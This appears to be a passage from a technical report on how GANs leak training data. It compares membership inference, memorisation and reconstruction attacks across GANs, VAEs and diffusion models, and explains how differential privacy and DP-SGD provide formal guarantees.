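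The attack works better the longer the GAN trains. With a training set of photos of the ten most photographed people, it was 80% accurate after 100 passes through the data and 98% after 400. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (Shateri, Messina and colleagues, 2023) plots how this happens on handwritten digits. At 100 passes, the discriminator gave training, test and synthetic images similar scores. Several hundred passes later, it gave high scores only to the training images.

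Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *PrivGAN*, derived a limit on how well any attacker can identify training records from the discriminator's scores alone. If half the records tested are training records, the attacker's share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones can't exceed the total variation distance between the scores of training records and those of other records. For an ordinary GAN trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, they estimated this distance at 0.91, so the best attacker would be right about 95% of the time.

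These figures greatly overstate the risk of releasing a generator. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *GAN-Leaks* that the discriminator has no use once training ends, and developers normally discard it. An attacker would get it only if the developers published the whole GAN, for example so that others could continue training it, or if someone stole it. The discriminator is also the network that trained on the real records, so its 100% leakage is compatible with the claim that the generator learns much less. Yet *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that attacks on GANs still often use the discriminator's raw score. Whether a high success rate is evidence about synthetic data therefore depends on which network the attacker had.

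### Attackers who hold the generator

A generator doesn't score records, so Chen and colleagues measured how closely it can reproduce a candidate record x:

1. Choose a starting input z and generate G(z). The search runs from two starting points, the average of the generator's usual inputs and whichever of a batch of random inputs gives the output nearest to x, and keeps the better result.
2. Measure the distance between G(z) and x. For images, this combines the difference in pixels with the difference in features from an image-recognition network, and a small penalty keeps z close to the inputs the generator normally receives.
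3. Adjust z to reduce the distance, using the gradient through the generator, and leave the generator's parameters alone. Repeat up to 1,000 times.
4. If the smallest distance is below a threshold, declare x a member.

A generator should be able to produce outputs closer to the records it learned from than to others, so the attack searches for the generator's closest match to a given record. Chen and colleagues tested the search on images that the generators had produced, and it recovered more than 99% of them. So when the search can't reproduce a real photograph, the most likely reason is that the generator can't produce it.

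An attacker who can choose the input z but can't see the generator's parameters, such as a user of an online service that lets users control the input, has to search without gradients, which works less well.

Chen and colleagues compared these situations on PGGAN, a face generator, trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection. They included every photograph of each person they selected, which makes members easier to detect.

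| What the attacker holds | AUC |
|---|---|
| Discriminator | 0.91 |
| Generator, including its parameters | 0.68 |
| Control over the generator's input | 0.58 |
| Synthetic images only | 0.52 to 0.56 |

Attacks become much less successful with each step away from the discriminator, which is good evidence for the modest version of the GAN argument. But 0.68 is still well above guessing, even though the generator received no real photographs. That result also comes from one particular search, and another might do better.

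### Attackers who have only synthetic records

A hospital that publishes only a synthetic table gives an attacker even less information. Hayes and colleagues showed that such an attacker can train a new GAN on the synthetic records and rank candidates by its discriminator's scores. This discriminator is never trained on real records either. The attack identified members with 40% accuracy on the faces and 37% on CIFAR-10, about four times the rate of guessing, but with only 22% accuracy on the retinas, where guessing would give 20%.

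The substitute gave its best results after 50,000 training steps with 32 synthetic images each, or 1.6 million in all. Training took about 42 minutes on one graphics card. An attacker could collect that many samples from an online generator, but not from a published table of 10,000 rows.

Chen and colleagues used a simpler method, generating 20,000 synthetic images and scoring each candidate by its distance to the nearest one. This did about as well as the substitute on faces, and better on medical records from a GAN trained on few patients. Hayes and colleagues had earlier tried the average distance to many synthetic images, which was no better than guessing. The likely reason is that a near copy appearing once in a thousand outputs hardly changes the average but does change the minimum. Going from 64 to 100,000 synthetic images raised the AUC on PGGAN only from 0.51 to 0.55.

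Weak signals like these become useful when an attacker can combine them. In 2019, Benjamin Hilprecht and colleagues introduced an attack that counts how many synthetic records fall within a certain distance of a candidate record. It barely beats guessing on single records, but it does better when the attacker has two batches of records, one from the training set and one not, and uses a majority vote across each batch to tell which is which. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran this version with 100,000 synthetic images, it was right 79% of the time on handwritten digits, 77% on faces and 62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone with a clinic's complete patient list could similarly try to tell whether the clinic's records were used in training.

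Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generated Distributions Are All You Need for Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed a third method. The attacker trains a classifier to separate the generator's output from a public dataset of similar images, then declares a candidate a member if the classifier puts it with the generator's output. The reported AUC for VQGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, was above 0.9. (VQGAN has a discriminator, but it also learns by reconstructing real images, so it isn't a standard GAN.)

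That figure probably has little to do with membership. The non-members in the test came from the other public dataset, so the classifier could succeed by telling the two collections apart. It would probably also have labeled an ImageNet photograph that VQGAN had never trained on as a member. Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test on two diffusion models, drawing both members and non-members from CelebA, and the AUC fell to about 0.54. The attack may be a good way to find out which collection a developer used, but it reveals little about whether one person's photograph was in the training set.

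Recent work on samples-only attacks has concentrated on tabular data. *MIA-EPT* (2025) tries to predict each column of a candidate's record from the other columns, on the theory that the prediction errors are smaller for members. To learn what errors to expect for members, the attacker first trains *shadow models*, which are imitations of the target trained on similar data whose members the attacker knows. This requires knowing the target's architecture. Hayes and colleagues found in 2017 that a shadow-model attack on a GAN did no better than guessing. But *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (2025) describes shadow models as the usual workaround when an attacker cannot access a model's internals, and lists GANs among the models on which membership inference can succeed.

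All of these attacks start with a candidate record. Recovering a record the attacker doesn't have is harder, and Sun, Zhu and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021) that they knew of no attack that reconstructed training data from a GAN or a VAE. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (2025) describes one that recovers part of the training set from GAN-made tables. It relies on *membership collisions*, which are synthetic rows that match real ones. The attacker has to work out which rows those are, and in a table with few columns some rows will match by chance.

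### Correcting for records that are easy to reproduce

The distance from a record to the closest synthetic record is a poor measure of membership on its own, because some records are easy for any generator to reproduce. A face against a plain wall will have a close match among the synthetic images even if it was never in the training set, and an unusual photograph that was in the training set may have no close match.

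Chen and colleagues corrected for this with *calibration*. The attacker trains a reference GAN on related data that doesn't include the candidate, and subtracts:

calibrated distance = distance to the target generator's best match − distance to the reference generator's best match

Suppose a typical patient is 0.2 from the target's best match and 0.2 from the reference's, while an unusual patient is 0.5 from the target's best match and 0.9 from the reference's. By raw distance to the target's match, the typical patient looks like the member. Calibration subtracts the reference distance, which gives the typical patient a score of 0 and the unusual patient a score of −0.4. The unusual patient now looks like the member, because the target reproduces that record much better than a comparable generator does.

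They also showed that this is close to the best possible attack under certain assumptions, mainly that a single reference model fairly represents all the models that training without the record might have produced. The later likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues extends the idea by using many reference models.

Calibration can reveal a leak that the raw distances don't. Chen and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN on the location histories of 4,096 Instagram users in New York. When the attacker had only synthetic records, the raw attack had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing, and the calibrated attack had 0.65. So a developer who checks only the distances between synthetic and real records could wrongly conclude that nothing leaks. On the CelebA faces, calibration generally helped most when the attacker had the generator itself. For PGGAN, it raised that attacker's AUC from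 0.59 to 0.68.

Newer attacks on tabular generators use the same principle. According to *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025), DOMIAS, DPI and Gen-LRA compare the density of synthetic records around a candidate record with the density of records from a reference dataset. If 1% of synthetic patients resemble the candidate but only 0.1% of reference patients do, the candidate was probably in the training set.

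### How success changes with the size of the training set

All the attacks on generators and synthetic records get weaker as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues measured this on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, the dataset used to test medGAN. They used a Wasserstein GAN and calibrated attacks, and their discriminator attack is the one from LOGAN.

| Training records | AUC with the discriminator | AUC with the generator | AUC with synthetic records only |
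|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 4,096 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 8,192 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

When the GAN was trained on about a thousand patients, publishing its synthetic records exposed membership almost as badly as publishing the real ones would have. With eight thousand, the attack barely worked, even though the discriminator still identified nearly every member. The gap between the columns grows with the size of the dataset, which suggests that a larger dataset protects people mainly by limiting what reaches the generator. Chen and colleagues warn that membership is highly likely to leak if the training set has fewer than about 10,000 records, and many medical datasets are smaller than that.

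The comparison with medGAN does not fit the indirect access argument. medGAN's decoder trains directly on real patient records, whereas the Wasserstein GAN's generator learns only from the critic. Yet with 1,024 patients and only synthetic records, the attack had an AUC of 0.55 on medGAN and 0.89 on the Wasserstein GAN, probably because medGAN fitted the data less closely. Chen and colleagues similarly found that the samples-only attack worked least well on the face generators that produced the poorest images.

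Hayes and colleagues' samples-only attack also lost its advantage over guessing as the training set grew, partly because they kept the pool of candidate records fixed. When 90% of the pool are members, guessing is already right 90% of the time.

Even when an attack's AUC is near 0.5, a few people in a large dataset may still be easy to identify. These papers mostly report averages, not the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, but Hayes and colleagues found that their samples-only attack was most accurate on the 20% of guesses it ranked highest.

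### Leaks that need no copied record

A generator can expose a person without coming close to any particular photograph of them. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, tested whether a GAN reveals who was in its training set to an attacker who has only other photographs of the same people. The attacker:

1. trains a face classifier on those other photographs, covering about 8,600 people in the main experiments;
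2. generates about twice as many faces as there are people, and has the classifier name the closest person for each;
3. flags anyone the classifier names more than twice, or more than 20 times for a stricter test.

One attack was tested on two GANs, LSGAN and StyleGAN, with training sets of 30 to 880 people. It worked well when the training set had few people, and some generated faces were plainly recognisable as someone from that set in a new pose. It did little better than guessing when the set had 880 people.

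However, that protection depended on each person having about the same number of photographs. In a second experiment, the training set had 40,000 photographs of 2,000 people, plus a small group of people with many more photographs each. The attack could still identify members of that group. Real collections are often this uneven. In the 2026 medical-imaging competition, a StyleGAN2 generator likewise retained patients' identities without copying their scans.

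Chen and colleagues also found that attacks on CelebA worked at least as well when the training set contained all of a person's photographs as when the photographs were chosen at random. For PGGAN, an uncalibrated attack with access to the generator had an AUC of 0.59 with all of a person's photographs and 0.54 with random ones.

Generators also reveal facts about the dataset as a whole. In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) generated a batch of synthetic faces, used a classifier to label each as male or female, and used the resulting proportion to estimate that of the training set. On CelebA, the estimate was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The error was 2.9 points for incomes in US census records and 9.7 points for the share of young people in another face collection. An attacker who can choose the generator's inputs can use shadow GANs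 to pick them, which gives better estimates from only about 100 images.

A GAN is meant to reproduce such proportions, so this is hardly a failure. It may embarrass a company that wants to keep the make-up of its data secret, but it doesn't directly expose any one person. Differential privacy isn't designed to prevent it, since one record barely changes a proportion.

Still, the proportions can help an attacker identify members. Zhou and colleagues adjusted the GAN-Leaks scores according to each candidate's attributes and the estimated make-up of the training set, and the AUC on CelebA rose from 0.52 to 0.61. If a training set is mostly women, a female candidate is more likely to be a member than a male one, so the attacker gains an advantage without learning anything specific to the candidate.

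### Defences without a formal guarantee

The easiest defence is to keep the discriminator from overfitting. Hayes and colleagues used *dropout*, which randomly switches off connections during training. On a larger subset of the face photographs, dropout reduced the discriminator attack's advantage over random guessing from 52 percentage points to 23, but training also took longer to produce plausible images.

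PrivGAN, from Mukherjee and colleagues, builds an attacker into training. It splits the training set into N parts and trains a separate generator and discriminator on each. Another network, the *privacy discriminator*, is trained to identify which generator produced a synthetic record, and the generators are trained to fool it. Records from a generator that had memorised its own part would be easy to identify, so this pushes all the generators towards what the parts have in common. The setting λ controls how much weight this has relative to realism.

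When a tenth of the face photographs were used for training, LOGAN's discriminator attack was 72% accurate against an ordinary GAN and 15% accurate against PrivGAN with λ = 0.1. Guessing would be 10% accurate. On CIFAR-10, the attack's accuracy fell from 72% to 57% at λ = 0.1 and to 15% only at λ = 10. The accuracy of the batch attack on synthetic images fell from 77% to 55% on faces at λ = 10. Image quality dropped as λ increased, and some kinds of image became over-represented.

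PrivGAN's results show why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. On faces at λ = 10, the LOGAN attack did slightly worse than guessing. But the total variation distance between members' and non-members' scores was still 0.26, so an attacker who made better use of those scores could be right about 63% of the time on a pool with equal numbers of each. Mukherjee and colleagues say that PrivGAN does not offer a guarantee like that of differential privacy.

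Shateri and colleagues add that splitting the data makes PrivGAN resource-intensive and unsuitable for small datasets, which are the ones most at risk. They proposed two alternatives that don't split it. MEGAN changes the loss so that the discriminator's output reveals less, and MIMGAN penalises the information that synthetic records carry about the training set. Both brought attacks down to about the level of guessing, with a small loss of quality. But the tests used attacks based on discriminator scores, because Shateri and colleagues considered the other known attacks on GANs little better than guessing. The results are therefore weaker evidence of protection against a stronger attack on the generator or its output, which are what an owner would normally release.

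## How much GANs leak compared with other generative models

GANs can leak training data, but most direct comparisons suggest that they leak less than variational autoencoders (VAEs) and diffusion models trained on the same images, sometimes by a factor of about two. This advantage disappears on some datasets, and training a GAN on too few records or for too long can more than cancel it.

A fair comparison would train a GAN and another generative model on the same records until their output is equally good, then run the same attack on each, using only the networks that a developer would release. Each comparison below fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

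### GANs and variational autoencoders

Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, ran the same attack on a DCGAN and a VAE. They trained the models on random tenths of three image collections: handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. They kept the training sets small to provoke overfitting.

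Mukherjee and colleagues later used this batch attack to test PrivGAN. The attacker distinguishes training images from others by their close matches among synthetic images. In this earlier study, each batch had 100 images, and the main experiments used up to a million synthetic images. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Images | Attack accuracy on the GAN | Attack accuracy on the VAE |
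|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Clothing | 70% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65% | 73% |

The CIFAR-10 gap could be due to chance, since each figure is uncertain by six or seven percentage points, and neither model produced recognisable objects. The other two gaps are large. On the clothing images, the GAN produced more detailed pictures than the VAE, so worse output doesn't explain why the GAN leaked less. This is good evidence for the claim, at least when the comparison is with a simple VAE.

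The size of the training set mattered even more. When Hilprecht and colleagues trained the VAE on 24,000 digits instead of 6,000, the attack's accuracy fell to 58%, compared with 75% for the GAN trained on 6,000. Randomly switching off half of the VAE's connections during training also reduced the attack's accuracy, to 65%, but made the images blurrier.

Both models also contain a network that an attacker can use to identify training images. A VAE's encoder and decoder together rebuild training images more accurately than other images, and an attacker who had both could identify individual CIFAR-10 training images with 98.5% accuracy. An attacker with the GAN's discriminator reached 97.6%. These figures don't apply when only the VAE's decoder or the GAN's generator is released.

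### Near copies of CIFAR-10 images

Diffusion models are the more important comparison, because they have largely replaced GANs as image generators. Nasr and colleagues compared five GANs and two diffusion models that other researchers had trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They generated about a million images from each model and counted how many different training images each model nearly reproduced.

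The test for copying used relative distance. In effect, a generated image counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than half its average distance to the 50 nearest. One generated sky was only 0.06 from its nearest training image but didn't count as a copy, because many other training images were about as close. Another image was 0.07 from its nearest match and did count, because almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away.

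| Model | Type | FID | Training images copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |

The most informative comparison is between StyleGAN-ADA and OpenAI-DDPM, because they have the same FID. OpenAI-DDPM, the diffusion model, copied about 0.6% of its training images, twice the 0.3% that StyleGAN-ADA copied. Every GAN tested copied fewer images than either diffusion model.

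Every GAN also copied some training images. If the training set were a hospital's scans, 150 patients would have a near copy of their scan in the output, even though the generator had only indirect access to the scans. An attacker would have to find those copies among a million images without the originals. Nasr and colleagues had the originals, so they describe the count as a check on what the models can reproduce, not as an attack.

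### Membership inference on the same data

Nasr and colleagues also trained 256 GANs on random halves of CIFAR-10, using three designs (BigGAN, MHGAN and StyleGAN), and ran a likelihood-ratio attack on them. For each candidate image, the attack compares the target model's loss with the losses of models that did and did not train on that image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified fewer than 30% of the GANs' training images and about 50% of the diffusion models'.

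This comparison probably understates the GAN's advantage in one respect. The attack on the GANs used the discriminator's loss, but a developer can delete the discriminator after training. The attack on the diffusion models used the network that generates the images, which has to be included when the model is shared. Chen and colleagues found that attacks on a face GAN were much weaker without the discriminator.

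In another respect, the comparison may overstate the GANs' advantage. The first version of the likelihood-ratio attack found only 7% of a diffusion model's training images at the same false positive rate. It reached 44% after Nasr and colleagues averaged the loss over many random draws of noise and over mirrored copies of the image. (They give 50% when they compare the models, without explaining the difference.) They mention no similar refinements to the GAN attack. Averaging over noise would not help against a discriminator, whose score doesn't depend on random noise in the same way, but mirrored copies might. Some of the gap could therefore come from a difference in how much effort went into each attack.

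*On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* makes a similar comparison for models trained with differential privacy.

### The images that both kinds of model copied

Nasr and colleagues also found that different models copied many of the same images. Their diffusion models reproduced 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, and a StyleGAN they trained on half of the data reproduced 361. The two sets had 244 images in common, whereas about 10 would be expected if each model copied images at random.

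The total of 1,280 comes from 16 diffusion models, each trained on a different random half of the data, while the total of 361 comes from a single GAN. The diffusion models therefore had a chance to copy more images, so the totals are not a fair measure of the gap between the two kinds of model.

The GAN also copied about 19% of the images that the diffusion models copied, compared with 0.7% of CIFAR-10 images in general. How easily a record can be copied seems to depend partly on the record itself. The people most exposed by a diffusion model are therefore likely to be among the most exposed by a GAN, even if the GAN exposes fewer people overall.

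Nasr and colleagues left the reason open. Repeated images may be one cause, because CIFAR-10 contains many near duplicates. Removing 5,275 images that closely resembled others reduced the number of images that a diffusion model copied from 1,280 to 986, so duplication can explain only part of the copying. The distance rule might also favour certain kinds of image, which would put the same images on both lists even if one of the models had not stored them.

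### Quality, capacity and training length

The twofold gap is between finished models that differ in much more than whether the generator had direct access to real records.

Nasr and colleagues observe that models with better image quality tend to memorise more. The best and worst models in their table fit this pattern, but DiffBigGAN has a far better FID than E2GAN and copied fewer images. Comparing models with equal FID is also an imperfect way to control for quality, because FID does not distinguish learning from copying.

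The comparison does not control for model size, and larger models can store more of their training data. Nasr and colleagues also tried to extract unusual photographs that appeared only once in the training data of large image generators. They recovered three of 500 from Google's Imagen, which has about 2 billion parameters, and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion, which has 890 million. They attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. Both are diffusion models, so a difference in leakage between two models need not come from how they receive real records.

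As a diffusion model trained, its image quality improved, and the share of training images that an attack identified at a 1% false positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%. Stopping earlier would have produced a worse model that leaked much less, so a comparison between a GAN and a diffusion model depends heavily on when each stopped training. In theory, both kinds of model best meet their training objectives by copying a finite dataset.

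StyleGAN-ADA, the GAN in the matched pair, randomly alters images during training to limit overfitting. The effect on copying is hard to predict, because Bai and colleagues found the strongest bias towards the training set in a GAN that used such alterations.

Nasr and colleagues mention the generator's indirect access to training records when they describe how GANs differ from diffusion models, and it is a plausible cause of the gap in copying. Isolating its effect would require training the same generating network on the same records to the same quality, once through a discriminator and once with a loss computed directly from the real records. Nasr and colleagues did not run that experiment, so their results show that these GANs copied less but do not establish the cause.

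### Copies that the distance rule misses

The count of 150 against 301 also depends on what the distance rule can detect. Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, re-examined StyleGAN2-ADA and an improved diffusion model, iDDPM, both trained on CIFAR-10. They generated 50,000 images from each and searched for copies using both the relative pixel distance from Nasr and colleagues and SSCD, a neural network designed to recognise copied images even after editing.

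The two measures produced very different lists, and each missed many copies that the other found. Ross and colleagues therefore checked the most likely candidates by eye, just under 500 images from the GAN and just under 600 from the diffusion model. They sorted the images into exact copies, partial copies and images that were not copies. A partial copy might keep the layout or main object of a training image but change its colours or background.

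For the GAN, only the SSCD candidates included partial copies, so a count based on pixels alone would have missed all of them. A face reproduced on a new background could harm the person as much as an exact copy.

Ross and colleagues do not state a total number of copies for each model, so their work cannot show whether the twofold gap would remain with a better search. They stopped checking each list where candidates no longer looked like copies, which was after the top 250 for the GAN and the top 300 for the diffusion model. These similar cut-offs weakly suggest a smaller gap, since a wider difference might be expected if the diffusion model had produced twice as many copies. But copies could be scattered unevenly above the cut-offs, so the cut-offs do not show how many there were.

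Their main contribution is an explanation of why models copy. It uses *local intrinsic dimension*, which is roughly the number of independent ways an image can change while remaining a plausible member of the dataset. A photograph of a busy street can change in many ways. A simple logo can change in very few, and an image that occurs repeatedly in exactly the same form may have a dimension of zero. Copying can then arise in two ways:

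- The data themselves allow little variation around an image, so even a model that had learned the population perfectly would reproduce it.
- The data allow plenty of variation, but the model has fitted one image too closely and produces too little.

Exact copies from both the GAN and the diffusion model were mostly of training images in parts of the data with little variation. This may help explain why the two kinds of model in the earlier study copied so many of the same images, although Ross and colleagues did not test those images.

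By contrast, the training images that the GAN partly copied had about as much variation around them as other images did, but the generator's output varied less around them than it should. The GAN had therefore overfitted to those images, even though its generator had never received them. Overfitting is harder to measure this way for simple images, because a generator's output varies little around them even when it has not copied anything.

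### Small collections of faces and medical images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images, far more than many medical collections. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research), tested generators on much smaller sets:

- 2,000 celebrity photographs, eight each of 250 people;
- 924 photographs of skin cancers;
- 2,000 chest X-rays.

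In Chung and colleagues' first attack, the attacker has the synthetic images and some records already known to be members or non-members. The attacker measures how similar each candidate is to its closest synthetic images, using features from an image-recognition network. The table gives the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate, where guessing would find 1% of them. Ranges cover the settings the researchers tried.

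| Generator | Faces | Skin cancers | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 3.4–4.5% | 2.8–3.2% | 2.4–5.3% |
| VAE | 11.0–26.7% | 5.2–10.1% | 2.9–3.6% |
| Diffusion model trained from scratch | 8.9% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned with LoRA | 7.3–8.7% | 7.8–9.8% | 4.0–24.0% |

LoRA adapts a large model by training a small number of added parameters. For the diffusion model trained from scratch, the table gives results for generating from pure noise. The model's other settings start from a partly noised image, and in those the attack found up to 25% of members on faces.

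On faces and skin cancers, the GAN leaked least of the four models. But the diffusion model's figure for faces varied by about five percentage points between runs, and there were so few skin images that a 1% false positive rate corresponds to only a handful of people. On chest X-rays, the GAN had no advantage over the VAE or the diffusion model trained from scratch.

The GAN also had an advantage because its developers had already trained it on a separate collection of faces. Chung and colleagues then adapted it to each dataset with some of the discriminator's layers frozen, which limits overfitting. The VAE and the first diffusion model learned only from the private images.

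The second attack suggests that the low percentages in the table understate the leakage. Chung and colleagues trained a classifier on the synthetic images and looked for members among the records on which it had a low loss. On the X-rays, this attack found 17% to 35% of the members behind the GAN's images, compared with 51% to 69% for the VAE, 41% to 70% for LoRA and 9% to 46% for the diffusion model trained from scratch. Anyone with the labelled synthetic X-rays could train such a classifier, so those images leaked far more than the first attack detected. The GAN still leaked less than the VAE and LoRA, but not consistently less than the diffusion model trained from scratch.

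Chung and colleagues also measured how useful the generated images were, by testing how well a classifier trained on them recognised real images. They concluded that diffusion models generally offer the better balance between usefulness and privacy. On skin cancers, classifiers were right 66% to 69% of the time when trained on the GAN's images, 72% to 75% when trained on LoRA's, and 73% when trained on real ones. The GAN may therefore leak less partly because it learns less about the data.

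The survey also gives an example in which LoRA was both more useful and more private than the GAN. On faces, the classifier attack found 1.2% of members for LoRA and 1.4% for the GAN. That difference is too small to mean much, since the GAN's result under the same attack ranged from 1.4% to 11.3% as the settings changed. The survey is good evidence that diffusion models can produce more useful images, but weaker evidence that they are more private.

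Differences among GANs can be just as large, as the two GANs from the 2026 ImageCLEFmedical competition showed. A hospital that chose a GAN because GANs leak less on average could still get one that retains its patients' identities.

According to Ross and colleagues' summary of the literature, GANs are less prone to memorisation than diffusion models, except on small datasets. They cite a comparison on brain scans and chest X-rays for the general rule and work by Feng and colleagues for the exception. Many of the cases in which people most want synthetic medical data involve small datasets.

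### Tables

For tables of personal data, a finding that every kind of generator leaks needs careful reading. Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, reported similar leakage from GANs, VAEs, diffusion models and language models. Their tests included CTGAN, the table generator whose critic trains on extra rows from rare categories, and PATE-GAN, a GAN designed to be differentially private. Their attack works like this:

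1. The attacker draws a large number of synthetic rows and converts them to numbers on a common scale.
2. A clustering program finds the regions where the rows are densest and discards isolated rows.
3. For each cluster, the attacker picks the *medoid*, the most central synthetic row.
4. Whoever evaluates the attack measures how far each medoid is from the nearest real record. The main score is the share of medoids that lie within a chosen distance.

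A real attacker could not carry out the last step, because it requires the private table. The score also does not include a comparison with people outside that table. Suppose many patients in a region are women of about 70 with high blood pressure. Any good generator will produce a cluster of such patients, and the cluster's medoid will be close to a real woman in the training data and about equally close to a woman who was never in it. Mustaquim and colleagues themselves attribute the overlap to learning the shape of the data, not to direct memorisation.

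Generators trained with differential privacy also leaked information. At strong privacy settings, that leakage probably reflects the population more than any individual. The results are good evidence that GANs reveal a population's structure much as other generators do, but they don't show much about whether GANs are more or less likely to expose a particular patient.

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, used *reconstruction attacks*, which separate the two. The attacker has the synthetic table and a few facts about a person, such as age, sex and postcode, and tries to fill in the rest. The researchers ran 14 such attacks against 13 ways of producing a protected table, on five datasets. Their entry had won a 2025 competition on this problem run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

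Their score gives more credit for rare values, so an attacker cannot do well by always guessing the most common one. A correct guess earns points equal to the number of people in the table divided by the number who share that value. If 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, correctly identifying one of them earns 100 points, and correctly identifying a healthy patient earns about 1.01. An attacker who says that everyone is healthy is right 99% of the time but earns only half the available points, for a score of 50 out of 100.

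To detect memorisation, Golob and colleagues ran each attack on people in the training table and on people from the same population who were not in it. If an attack scores 60 on the first group and 59 on the second, its success depends very little on whether a person is in the data. Scores of 60 and 45 would suggest memorisation. They found that most successful reconstruction depended little on whether the person was in the table. But two releases that allowed equally good guesses about outsiders could differ eightfold in how much they had memorised about the people in the table, which the overall score alone would have hidden.

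Methods that edit the real table, by suppressing some cells or swapping values between people, were the most exposed. Among the methods that generate new rows, only the diffusion model, TabDDPM, came close to them, and it was also the only one that similarly memorised individuals. On this evidence, the GAN, CTGAN, was less exposed than the diffusion model, but so were a VAE and statistical methods that train directly on the real table.

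The diffusion model's risk fell mainly on atypical people, such as those from rare demographic groups. This fits the argument that a loss containing the real records exposes unusual people most, but the comparison doesn't prove this is the cause. A low reconstruction score can also mean a generator has missed real relationships in the table, which would make its data less useful.

Golob and colleagues also compared reconstruction with membership inference. The two tests ranked the generators almost identically but gave conflicting signals for about a third of individual records. A GAN that does well on one test may therefore still expose people in ways that only the other would detect.

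## How differential privacy turns indirect access into a guarantee

Leakage measurements cover only the GANs and attacks that were tested. A hospital about to publish synthetic records needs a limit on leakage that holds for its own generator, even against attacks not yet invented. Differential privacy can provide one, and a GAN's structure helps because the proof uses the fact that the generator has no direct access to real records.

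### The post-processing theorem

By the post-processing theorem, if a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then F(M(X)) is also (ε, δ)-differentially private for any function F.

F can use random numbers and be as complicated as training a neural network, but it cannot use the private data X again. To prove the theorem, take any set S of final outputs, and let R be the set of intermediate results that F turns into something in S. The final output is in S exactly when M(X) is in R, and the definition of differential privacy already applies to every R. If F uses random numbers, the same argument holds for each draw of them, and therefore on average.

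In a GAN, M is the discriminator's training and F is everything the generator does with the result. Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023) state in *Private GANs, Revisited* that the generator interacts with the sensitive data only through the discriminator's parameters, so once those are private it needs no protection of its own. This adds the premise missing from the argument that the generator never sees real data, which is that the discriminator's parameters must be private.

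When a generator is trained with differential privacy, the guarantee is the same for a million published samples as for one, and it still holds if the owner publishes the generator itself. The theorem that Lin and colleagues proved for ordinary GANs gives no guarantee beyond a few thousand samples, even under optimistic assumptions.

The post-processing theorem gives no useful guarantee for a generator trained against an ordinary discriminator, because that discriminator has no useful ε to pass on. The generator may still leak little, since later processing can't increase what a result reveals about a record, and in BigGAN it seems to have reduced it a lot. But the theorem doesn't give the size of that reduction. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide written mostly at Google, calls the belief that synthetic data is inherently private "a common and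 dangerous misconception".

The premise also covers every route from the data to the generator, and some GANs have more than one. CTGAN's column statistics, medGAN's pre-trained decoder and the comparisons in memorisation rejection are all extra routes. Noise in the discriminator's training would not protect these routes, so each would need its own noise and its own share of the privacy budget.

### DP-SGD step by step

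The usual way to make a network's training private is DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, developed from earlier methods. They considered adding noise only to the finished network. But there is usually no tight limit on how much one record can change the final parameters, and enough noise for the worst case would make the network useless. DP-SGD limits each record's influence during training instead:

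1. *Sample.* The program includes each of the N records in the batch with probability q, so a batch has about L = qN records.
2. *Compute.* It calculates a separate gradient for every record in the batch.
3. *Clip.* If a record's gradient is longer than a chosen length C, the program shortens it to C and keeps its direction.
4. *Add noise.* It adds up the clipped gradients, adds a random number with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by L.
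5. *Update.* It moves the parameters using this noisy average.
6. *Account.* It adds the step's privacy cost to a running total, and training stops when the total reaches the budget.

The guarantee requires both clipping and noise. Without clipping, a very unusual record could produce a gradient large enough to stand out from any fixed amount of noise. An attacker who knew the other records could detect even a tiny change in the average if no noise were added.

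When the one-record GAN described earlier was trained without clipping or noise, the discriminator's parameter w moved to x/2, and an attacker could recover the record x by multiplying the generator's output by four. With C = 1 and σ = 4, a patient diagnosed 4 years ago has a gradient of 2, which is clipped to 1, so w becomes 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 4. The attacker's estimate of x is then 2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 8. A patient diagnosed 40 years ago would produce the same distribution, and an empty dataset would produce 0 plus the same noise. At δ = 0.00001, this single round has an ε of about 0.93. The generator had only indirect access to x in both versions, so the patient's protection came from the clipping and noise.

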